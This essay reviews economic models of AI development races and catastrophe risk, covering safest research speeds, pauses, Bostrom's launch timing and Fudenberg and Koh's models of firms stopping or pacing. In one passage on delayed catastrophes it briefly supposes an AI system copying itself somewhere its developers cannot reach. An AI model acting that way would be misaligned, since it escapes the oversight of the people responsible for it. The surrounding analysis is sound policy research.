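where a is state hazard, which the contestant's existing systems generate even if research stops, and bs is step hazard, which is proportional to the speed of progress. The last term is a penalty for rushing. It grows faster than speed does, perhaps because people in a hurry skip tests. Dividing by s gives the hazard per unit of progress:

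h/s = a/s + b + cs

Going faster reduces a/s, because existing systems have less time in which to cause an accident, but it increases cs. The step hazard b stays the same. Setting the derivative −a/s² + c to zero gives the safest speed:

s = √(a/c)

For example, measuring time in months, let a = 0.002, b = 0.05 and c = 0.8. The safest speed is √0.0025, or 0.05. The risks for a single contestant are:

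| Success rate per month | Average race without an accident | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 months | 20.5% |
| 0.05 | 20 months | 11.5% |
| 0.10 | 10 months | 13.0% |

For several identical contestants racing until the first success, the safest speed and the risks are the same, but the race is shorter.

Going at half the safest speed is exactly as dangerous as going at twice the safest speed. With these numbers, the risk is 13.0 percent in both cases. Step hazard has no effect on the safest speed, but it sets a minimum risk. Even if the state hazard and the penalty for rushing were both zero, the risk would be 0.05/1.05, or about 5 percent.

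Fear of a long race can be read as a belief that a is large compared with c, and fear of a fast race as the opposite belief. Dividing the state hazard by four would halve the safest speed, while dividing the penalty for rushing by four would double it. The step hazard might be the largest of the three, but it doesn't affect which speed is safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study a related trade-off for a single decision-maker with no rivals.

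The safest speed for one lab also depends on how fast the others are moving. Suppose two labs are rushing at 0.1 and a third cares only about avoiding a catastrophe. The third lab should speed up as long as the hazard it adds for each extra unit of progress, b + 2cs, is less than the hazard per unit of progress in the race as a whole. Its safest speed is therefore about 0.06, slightly faster than if all three could agree to slow down, and the total risk is 12.7 percent.

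If the third lab instead stops its research but keeps its existing systems in use, the risk is 13.8 percent, compared with 13.0 percent if it had rushed along with the others. The risk is higher because its systems still create hazard but it no longer helps to end the race. If it also withdraws its systems, the risk returns to 13.0 percent. Neither option is safer than rushing here, but this depends on the assumption that the first success makes everyone safe. If each lab instead carried on until it succeeded itself, one lab's full withdrawal would remove a separate source of danger.

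If every contestant stops, the state hazard continues indefinitely because no one finishes the race. As s approaches zero, a/s grows without limit and the probability of catastrophe approaches 1. If a is 0.002 per month, a single halted contestant would take about five years to accumulate the same risk as finishing at the safest speed. Three would take less than two years.

Halting indefinitely is therefore safe only if a falls too. If a halves every year, a single contestant's state hazard adds up to 0.035 over an unlimited future, a risk of 3.4 percent. If a halves every five years, the total is 0.17 and the risk is 16 percent, which is higher than the risk of finishing at the safest speed. Halting and finishing at the safest speed are equally dangerous if a halves roughly every three and a half years.

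The value of *a* would fall only if developers withdrew dangerous systems or safety work caught up with those systems, as it does during a pause in the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh.

### The most reckless contestant and the careless loser

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models the risk to everyone as set by the most reckless contestant, rather than by adding up the contestants' accident rates. Each contestant chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, for example how much its AI may do independently. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and give the contestant a better chance of winning. But if any contestant reaches a critical level of looseness, which nobody knows in advance, a catastrophe harms them all.

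A player that is more cautious than its most reckless rival reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. Unless players choose at random, they therefore all adopt equally loose restrictions in equilibrium, even if some value winning more than others. The player who values winning most determines how strict those restrictions can be. There is always an equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, since no player can reduce the risk by being careful alone.

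Polborn works through an example in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. A catastrophe costs each player 1, winning is worth π to the player who values it most, and losing is worth nothing. A parameter α measures how strongly the competition favours the more powerful technology. In the safest equilibrium, as long as it lies below the loosest level that players can choose, the probability of catastrophe is

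P = 1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ))

With π = 0.1, winning is worth only a tenth of what the catastrophe costs. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Two players are the worst case. With more players, slightly loosening restrictions is less likely to decide whether a player wins, so the player gains less from it. The main harm to the player, its own death in a catastrophe, doesn't shrink in the same way, because dying is just as bad for it when many others die too. Polborn shows that two players remain the worst case whenever π is no greater than 1. A single developer would choose a safer level because it has no one to beat.

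This is almost the reverse of the fixed-length race, where each new lab adds the same amount to the cumulative hazard. The results differ partly because Polborn's players respond to one another and partly because careful players can't cause an accident unless a reckless one would cause the same accident anyway. The second assumption seems too favourable to careful labs if catastrophes can also result from bad luck. Four careful labs might then have more accidents between them than one careless lab.

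Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extend their basic model so that both the winner and the loser affect the risk. The basic model follows that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which precautions slow a team down, but adds some luck in who wins. In it, only the winner's safety level matters. In the extension, the winner's safety level has a weight of γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's has a weight of 1 − γ. Their reason is that technology races often involve a series of tests. In the space race, for example, the United States failed a satellite test in December 1957 before succeeding two months later. If each test is risky, the loser's tests are risky as well.

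The simplest case is one in which neither state knows its capability and the state with even slightly better performance always wins. With e for enmity and μ for the range of capabilities, as before, both states choose

safety level = μ(γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)) / (2e)

or total safety if that comes to more than 1. If only the winner counts, so that γ = 1, this is the formula of Armstrong and colleagues for two teams. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50 percent, as in the earlier example. If the winner and loser count equally, it rises to 75 percent. With enmity at 0.5, it rises from zero to 25 percent.

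The loser's influence makes both states less careful. Cutting safety still improves a state's chance of winning by the same amount, but the state's own safety level now has less effect on whether its victory ends in disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect, because each state lowers its own chance of winning by taking precautions, while some of the benefit goes to its rival. When states know their own capabilities but not their rivals', a selection effect adds to the risk: moderately strong states become the most reckless, and they are fairly likely to win. The risk also rises with the loser's weight in simulations where all states know each other's capabilities.

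Both contestants contribute to the danger in this model, but the model does not include the length of the race. Showing that every contestant can cause a catastrophe is therefore not enough to show that a longer race is riskier.

### Danger that does not grow with time

In *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity Loss and Ecological Events*, the resource economists Tsur and Zemel distinguish two ways an ecosystem might collapse when people draw on a resource that supports it, such as a lake. In an endogenous event, the ecosystem collapses because the water falls below a critical level that nobody knows in advance. People can avoid all further risk of this by never letting the water fall below the lowest level it has already reached. In an exogenous event, something like disease or bad weather causes the collapse. This can happen at any time, so no policy is completely safe against it, but a lower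 water level makes the ecosystem more vulnerable.

The same distinction applies to capability. Suppose that AI causes a catastrophe if it reaches some unknown level, and that there is a 30 percent chance that this level lies between today's systems and the finish. The race then carries a 30 percent risk whether it takes one year or ten, because the contestants have to pass through the same levels. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the dangerous part of that range and everyone stops halfway through that part, they can wait for five years without adding to the risk. If there has been no catastrophe by the time they resume, the remaining risk is 15/85, or about 18 percent.

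If the threshold is the same for every lab, those that follow the leader add no risk, because the leader has already tested the levels they pass through. If each lab's system has its own independent threshold, and three labs pass through all the levels, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. Each lab then adds risk, but how long it takes still doesn't matter, because a threshold contributes only to the step hazard in the formula for the accident rate.

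The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was a fear of this kind. Polborn remarks that in any given simulation of the explosion, the probability of ignition is either 0 or 1, but people don't know whether they have the right simulation. Once the first bomb had gone off safely, setting off another of the same kind would not have raised this danger again. Larger bombs might have, and their designers didn't always know how large the explosion would be. An early hydrogen bomb test had two and a half times the calculated yield because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope in the fuel.

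Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, observe that the two standard approaches differ in what people learn when no catastrophe has occurred. In models with a known hazard rate, people learn nothing, and the danger next month is the same as before. In models with an unknown threshold, they learn that the level reached so far is safe.

A quiet period is only weak evidence about which approach is right. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a threshold that makes current systems perfectly safe and to a constant hazard of 1.5 percent a month. If the labs spend two years at the same level of capability without a catastrophe, the probability of the constant hazard falls only from 50 percent to 41, because that outcome was quite likely on either view.

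Liski and Salanié argue that both approaches overlook the delay between triggering a catastrophe and seeing it happen. Their example is the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have passed the temperature at which catastrophic melting becomes inevitable. They call the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe the "legacy of the past". This probability rises when people enter untested territory and falls as time passes without a disaster. An equivalent for AI might be a system that has copied itself somewhere its developers can't reach but has not yet done any damage.

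A delay between trigger and catastrophe makes time matter again, though not in the way that a constant hazard does. In the earlier example, the race stops halfway, with a 15 percent chance that it has already crossed the threshold. If a catastrophe takes a year on average to appear after its trigger, and the labs advanced quickly, the chance that one is still coming is close to 15 percent when they stop. It falls to 6 percent after a year without a catastrophe and to 2 percent after two. An observer would see a hazard that continued during the pause and gradually faded, and might blame the pause for it. But the pause would not have caused any of these catastrophes, and resuming immediately would not have prevented them unless faster progress led to a remedy.

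A quick climb leaves a larger legacy than a slow one to the same level, because a disaster has had less time to appear. How a planner should respond to a large legacy depends on whether caution can still limit the damage. If it can, as when a lockdown protects hospitals during an epidemic, Liski and Salanié find that the planner should retreat further at first when the legacy is larger, and can then return to the old level and perhaps go beyond it. If caution can do little to limit the damage, a larger legacy makes the planner less cautious, because the catastrophe is probably coming anyway and the planner would rather take the benefits available before it arrives.

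## Whether faster progress lowers total risk for a single decision-maker

Someone who controlled all AI development would still have to choose a speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that, for technology as a whole, slower is often not safer, though many people assume it is. It concludes that if dangerous technologies already exist, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and could well be high.

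The argument goes back to Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020), which suggested that humanity might be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing that. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but get humanity through this period sooner. A forum post titled *Summary* explains the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that the risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In a joint version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) tied the hazard to technology instead, which they believe answers Thorstad.

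### Less time at each level

Let A be the level of technology, λ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and v(A) the speed at which technology is advancing when it gets there. Advancing by a small amount dA takes a time dA/v, so the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ λ(A(t)) dt = ∫ (λ(A)/v(A)) dA

The left-hand integral adds up state hazard over time, and the right-hand one adds it up over levels of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that technology always moves forward, so civilisation passes through every level once, whatever the speed. Doubling the speed over some range of levels halves the state hazard that accumulates there and leaves the hazard at other levels unchanged.

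If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, everything later would also come ten years earlier, so the jump would cut ten years out of the hazard curve and add nothing to it. The hazard rate could still rise immediately, so people living through the acceleration might think it was making them less safe.

Stopping progress makes a catastrophe certain in this model, as it does for labs that halt while their systems stay just as dangerous. Reversing progress is little better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower than today's for a while, but people would then have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

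Faster progress can save civilisation only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for H to be finite. Otherwise a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, and a temporary acceleration can change only when. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that in this case faster growth may shorten civilisation's life expectancy. Someone who cared mainly about the next fifty years could reasonably prefer to stay at a low level of technology with a low hazard.

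A high peak in the hazard curve doesn't by itself invalidate the argument that faster progress lowers total risk, though a commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that a high enough peak would. If crossing the peak at normal speed adds 3 to the cumulative hazard, crossing it twice as fast adds 1.5, and the chance of surviving the crossing rises from 5 percent to 22 percent. The height matters more to someone who could avoid the peak altogether, or who might get stuck at the top.

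### Buying safety with growth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard can fall because safety is a luxury. In their model, a planner decides what fraction x of potential consumption people enjoy and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a profitable but risky process or paying for pandemic detection. In their numerical example, the hazard is proportional to Ax², where A is the level of technology. Halving x therefore cuts the hazard by three-quarters, while better technology raises it unless the planner lowers x enough to compensate.

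When people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Eventually the planner starts to trade consumption for safety, and the hazard falls from then on. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

How fast the hazard falls depends on γ, which here measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. The planner weighs the benefit of consuming 1 percent more against the damage from the extra hazard. The benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption, and the damage is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of civilisation's future. If γ is above 1, the value of the future levels off as consumption grows, so the hazard has to fall in proportion to C^(1−γ). At γ = 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner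 treat as a central estimate, quadrupling consumption halves the hazard. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

In their example, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rises for about 25 years and then declines, in the long run by only 0.4 percent a year. The probability that civilisation survives indefinitely is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that probability by about 0.7 of a percentage point, but permanently doubling the growth rate would at least halve the cumulative hazard, from 0.43 to about 0.22 or less, and raise the probability of survival to about 81 percent or more.

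Expected growth also helps, because a planner who foresees a richer future has more to protect and sets stricter policy now. Growth can continue forever and still be too slow for civilisation to survive. With these numbers, if technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, it would have to grow faster than the fifth power for civilisation to have any chance of surviving indefinitely.

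### When hurrying raises the hazard

The argument so far assumes that reaching a level of technology sooner does not raise the hazard at that level. The main objection is that it may: squeezing ten years of progress into five shortens the period of exposure, but hurrying could make each level more dangerous.

*AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, applied Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result directly to AI. In its example, ten steps towards safe AI could take twenty years or five. At a steady hazard of 1 percent a year, the quicker route would lower the total risk from 18 percent to 5 percent. But if moving four times as fast made the annual hazard six times as high, the total risk would rise to 26 percent.

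Trammell and Aschenbrenner study this under the name of transition risk, which is like step hazard except that it may depend on speed. They let the hazard rate be proportional to v^ζ. Since the time spent at each level is proportional to 1/v, the cumulative hazard is proportional to v^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed then has these effects on the transition risk from a given stretch of progress, if policy doesn't respond:

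| ζ | Cumulative hazard at double speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% lower |
| 1 | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 100% higher |

At ζ = 1, this is ordinary step hazard. The danger depends only on which experiments people run, so running one five years earlier doesn't change the total risk, although never running it would avoid its risk. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption in a "Russian roulette" model of technological development.

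If ζ is above 1, the hazard is strictly convex: it rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, so running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another. This might happen if the same few specialists had to supervise every experiment.

When state risk is also present, slowing down raises it while lowering the other kind of risk, the same trade-off that gave a lab its safest speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate may then be finite but is still positive if there is any state risk, in a passage of the 2025 version quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business blog 2PM. A positive safest rate rules out only a permanent stop. The world could still be going faster than that rate, in which case slowing down would make it safer. The finding therefore doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that civilisation can reduce its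 danger only by moving forward.

Faster progress can also raise the cumulative hazard, because some safeguards improve with time rather than with technology. Laws take time to pass, and researchers need time to understand what they have built. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result that works this way. The hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology, so it rises with technology but falls over time as safeguards improve. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and civilisation has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls too slowly, so the cumulative hazard is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

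Gan applies similar reasoning to AI in a calibrated scenario in which, at full speed, the final 18 months of development carry a 75 percent risk. A twelve-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the early systems are not very dangerous. Safety research during the pause cuts the cumulative hazard after it from 1.39 to 0.49, and the total risk falls to 40 percent. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that the risk would be 40 percent, so the result is not independent evidence that pausing works. It does illustrate how little risk an early delay could add if later systems are far more dangerous than early ones.

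Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that good policy responds to speed. If more experiments run at once, the planner has more reason to spend on safety, and some precautions protect against all of them. For example, testing wastewater for new pathogens works as well for ten laboratories as for one. If γ is 1.5 and the hazard depends on x², then once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 5, instead of below 1. They warn that their model exaggerates this effect, because other precautions, such as a laboratory's safety equipment, have to be bought separately for each experiment. They also concede that a severe and lasting enough policy failure would reverse their conclusion.

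The reply is stronger for a planner who can adjust quickly. If a government takes three years to tighten its rules and AI passes through the dangerous levels in two, the tighter rules come too late to help.

### When to operate

Bostrom asks the narrower question of when the world should launch superintelligence if the aim is to give people alive today the longest and best lives they can expect. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, partly in reply to people who compare it to Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but without superintelligence about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive would eventually die too.

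In the simplest version, the world either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. People have 40 years left on average without it. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

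which holds for any p below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the prize. If success added only 20 years, it would be 33 percent.

The choice becomes more interesting when waiting makes the launch safer. Bostrom lets the risk fall as p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate of safety progress. Let m₀ be the present death rate, 1/40 a year, and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year. The best time to launch is

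t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if this is negative. The formula gives the following waits:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
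| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. If it is very slow, many people die while waiting for a small improvement, though the wait may still be worthwhile when the initial risk is extreme. Under the formula, launching can be the best choice even when the risk is still high. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is as soon as the probability of extinction is down to 19 percent.

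Other considerations move the best launch date earlier or later. With a 50 percent initial risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, the centuries of life they might gain count for less, and the wait grows to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. Reluctance to gamble with one's remaining years favours a later launch. Giving priority to the worst off generally favours an earlier one, because people who are old or ill have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch.

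### Where a pause is worth most

Bostrom expects safety research to progress at an uneven rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system and get its help with the work. Bostrom supposes that progress would then be very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for about another year, before slowing as researchers ran out of easier problems.

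A pause is therefore worth most just after developers can build AGI and before they deploy it fully. In Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at that point often lasts months or a few years. In some scenarios, speeding up the earlier research is also worthwhile because developers reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom's advice is to reach AGI quickly and then deploy it slowly ("swift to harbor, slow to berth").

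If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the best launch date depends on their results. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The advice to pause late assumes that the finished system can be kept harmless while people study it. Bostrom allows for near-AGI systems making the world more dangerous, for example through new bioweapons, and finds that doubling the death rate modestly shortens the best pause. But in Bostrom's model, the AGI itself can cause extinction only when its developers launch it. Gan instead assumes that a system is dangerous while it is in use. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the state hazard reaches about 0.6 a month by the end,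 which means a 45 percent chance of catastrophe over one month at that rate. If Gan's assumption is more accurate, a late pause makes sense only when developers shut the system down or confine it securely.

Pausing may also make later progress more abrupt. Bostrom mentions more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, one of which is that chips and algorithms might keep improving while AI development stood still. Capability could then leap forward when the pause ended, compressing the dangerous period and leaving people no chance to learn from the systems in between.

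Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work. Someone whose only aim was humanity's survival would not count ordinary deaths against waiting, only the chance of some other existential catastrophe in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, the figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the best wait in the case above rises from 9.4 years to about 38, and the remaining risk at launch is below 1 percent. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper, which found that even very long delays could be best from this wider point of view.

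Bostrom acknowledges that people alive today may also care whether humanity continues after them, but he leaves that preference out of the calculation. He also says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

### From technology in general to AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result concerns an acceleration that brings forward everything that affects the hazard, so that vaccines, for example, arrive sooner along with engineered pathogens. Speeding up AI capabilities without also speeding up safety research is closer to their counterexample. Their model therefore doesn't establish the conclusion in *Faster, Please!* that slowing AI may be the greatest risk of all. They also note that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce risk more than speeding or slowing all research.

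Slowing AI also differs from the stagnation they warn against. If AI stopped at today's level, medicine and most other technologies could still advance, and people could still grow richer and buy more safety. This might happen more slowly without better AI, but the hazard from everything else would not stay fixed.

The effect of wealth on safety is probably too slow to matter much in a short AI race. An economy growing at 2 percent a year gets about 3 percent richer in 18 months. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, once the planner is spending on safety, raising the technology level by 3 percent reduces the hazard by only about 0.6 percent. If AI doubled that level before the most dangerous stage, the hazard would fall by about 13 percent, but the dangers of the new systems could easily outweigh that reduction.

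The best argument for applying the result to AI is that safe, advanced AI might end other existential risks, so delay prolongs them. McAleese weighed this argument against safety research. But if those other risks total 0.1 percent a year, getting AI a year sooner reduces the total risk by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Anyone who thinks AI carries a risk of 10 or 20 percent, and that another year of safety research would reduce that risk even slightly, should expect the delay to be worth it on these grounds.

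Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. Growth reduces risk in their model partly because it brings strict regulation sooner. This requires a planner who can impose the regulation, and competing countries have none. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that a country may develop dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich it becomes.

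## Whether rivals would stop or slow down on their own

Without a planner, an AI race slows down only if the contestants choose to slow down. In Tan's preemption model they don't, because each state expects that if it holds back, its rival will deploy. If companies can watch each other and respond, one may stop and prompt its rival to stop too. The first company then gives up some growth but protects the profits it already has. Fudenberg and Koh analyse this possibility in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms can only stop for good, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where they can also slow down and start again.

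### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop a technology at the same fixed speed, each deciding when to stop permanently. A firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. A disaster would end both firms' profits forever, and its hazard rate λ depends only on the leader's technology. Once both firms have stopped, they can keep profiting from what they have built without further risk.

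Suppose the firms are level, and one of them considers carrying on for a moment while the other stands still. The extra progress would raise all its future profits by some percentage, but the extra hazard puts all of those profits at risk. The firm should therefore stop as soon as

proportional growth in profit from its own progress ≤ λ

If progress raises the firm's profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, the firm continues at a hazard rate of 40 percent a year and stops at 60 percent. It tolerates such high hazards because it loses only its own profits in a disaster. A firm that also cared about the harm to others would stop sooner.

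The point at which two level firms first meet this condition is a ceiling. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond it in any equilibrium. The proof works backwards. Once one firm has stopped at the ceiling, the other has nothing to gain by continuing, so it stops too. Each firm therefore knows at the ceiling that its rival will stop if it does. Continuing would leave it worse off than stopping, even in the best case, where its rival stands still anyway.

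There is also a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to advance, so the last firm to stop always reaches at least the floor. The firms either stop together at the ceiling or at different times, both before reaching it.

In one of their examples, each firm's progress increases the value of the prize it is competing for at a rate of 30 percent a year. It also wins the firm a larger share, which adds another 50 points when the firms are level. The hazard rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows at a rate of 40 percent a year. (The model has no fixed unit of time, so calling it a year is only for illustration.) The cumulative hazard then gives these probabilities:

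| Where both firms stop | Years of development | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The best point for the two firms together | 1.0 | 22% |
| The floor | 1.9 | 44% |
| The ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these values, both firms continue until they reach the ceiling. Both would be better off stopping after a year, because when both advance, their gains in market share cancel out and leave only the 30 percent. But if one firm stopped then, its rival would continue, since it could still gain share. The firms don't race forever because they can watch each other, but this doesn't make the race safe.

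### Slow detection and distrust

When one firm stops, its rival may not find out for some time. Until the rival does, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the hazard. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although equilibria in which both stop still exist.

To find out how long is long enough, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler case. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, the hazard rate is constant and above α, and the firm discounts the future at rate r. With immediate detection, both firms would stop at once. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium when the average delay exceeds

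(λ − α + β)/(rα)

With α at 50 percent a year, β at 25 percent, r at 10 percent and a hazard rate of 100 percent a year, the delay has to exceed 15 years. If the hazard rate is only just above 50 percent, 5 years is enough, or 20 months if the firms also discount the future at 30 percent a year. A large company would probably struggle to conceal for 20 months whether it was still training new models, though a state might manage it.

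With faster detection, each firm wants the other to stop first. Suppose that in the example with the 100 percent hazard rate, detection takes a month on average. Stopping second instead of first is then worth about half a year's profit to a firm, but every month that both hold out costs each a little more than that, so neither has reason to hold out for long. As the detection delay gets shorter, the firms' likely overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion.

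Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. Stopping beside such a rival achieves nothing, because the rival alone keeps the hazard going. If news takes two years on average and the other values stay the same, the outcome depends as follows on the probability that each firm gives to its rival being willing to stop:

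| Probability that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop at once or may race forever |
| Above 17% | Willing firms may stop at once, and there is a limit on the chance that they race forever |

At 50 percent, for example, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. These thresholds look easy to meet only because the hazard rate is twice the rate at which progress raises profit. At a hazard rate of 60 percent a year, disaster is certain unless each firm thinks its rival is at least 38 percent likely to be willing.

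Below the lowest threshold, two firms that would both gladly stop can race to disaster because neither is sure enough that the other would stop too. Above it, firms can still be wrong about each other. If each firm actually has a 50 percent chance of being the type that never stops, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of them is that type, and disaster then follows whatever the other firm does.

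Faster detection doesn't always help when trust is low. At a probability of about 8 percent, the firms can still agree to stop on the same day if news takes more than 28 months on average, because waiting to check on a rival would mean racing dangerously for a long time. If news takes between 7 and 28 months, the shorter wait tempts both firms to check first, so each waits for the other to stop and disaster is certain. Below 7 months, a firm can safely stop first, since a willing rival will soon follow. An inspection scheme that cut the delay from three years to one would therefore make matters worse in this example.

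### Slowing down until safety catches up

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several other companies soon supported the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines whether profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each of the two firms can now choose any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. The safety threshold advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no hazard while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, the hazard may increase with the leader's distance from the threshold.

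Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait for it. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance only as fast as the threshold does, with no risk. Pacing therefore usually requires the leader to give up its lead.

If the hazard rate is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold, two cutoffs determine which of these is an equilibrium:

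- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below it, either firm can do better by racing, whatever the other does. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down alone. If the hazard is above it, a leader gains by dropping back to the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows. When the hazard increases with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable.

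With α at 30 percent a year and β at 20 percent, the cutoffs are:

| Speed of safety progress (share of full speed) | Only racing below | Only pacing above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% a year | 24% a year |
| 50% | 5% a year | 15% a year |
| 80% | 2% a year | 6% a year |

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because firms have to slow down less to stay safe. But a hazard too low to make firms slow down can still be very dangerous. If staying safe requires going at half speed and racing carries a hazard of 4 percent a year, the firms race, and the probability of disaster reaches 55 percent after 20 years and keeps rising towards certainty.

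Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two level firms on the threshold would each get a value of 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gets only 0.340 if it slows until the rival catches up, and 0.345 if it keeps racing. Both firms would therefore prefer that both pace, but neither wants to slow down first. They can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one departs from it. In this range, the threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

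The firms may also be too far above the threshold to be willing to pause. Suppose that safety advances at half speed, the hazard rate above the threshold is 10 percent a year, the discount rate is 15 percent, and α and β are as in the table. Two level firms will then wait for safety to catch up only if they are less than about 1.6 years of full-speed work above the threshold. If they start on the threshold and race, they pass this point after a little over three years. A pause at that point would last another three years or so and carry a 28 percent risk of disaster. Beyond that point, they prefer to keep racing, even though this eventually makes disaster certain. So in this model, a long race accumulates hazard and can also leave the firms unwilling to end it.

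### What a pause achieves in the two models

In *Racing to Ruin*, a joint stop ends the hazard, so the only obstacle to stopping past the ceiling is whether the rival will stop too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a pause also becomes less attractive the longer safety takes to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what would happen in the first model if the hazard continued forever at the level it had reached. A firm then faces that hazard whether it stops or not, and carrying on costs it only the increase. The condition for stopping becomes

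proportional growth in profit from its own progress ≤ λ′/(r + λ)

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. A constant hazard, however severe, can't stop this race. Making every level of technology equally more dangerous prolongs it, because firms that will probably lose everything anyway have little left to protect. In the earlier example with the growing prize, the right-hand side never exceeds 40 percent, while the left-hand side stays at 80 percent for as long as the firms are level, so the ceiling disappears.

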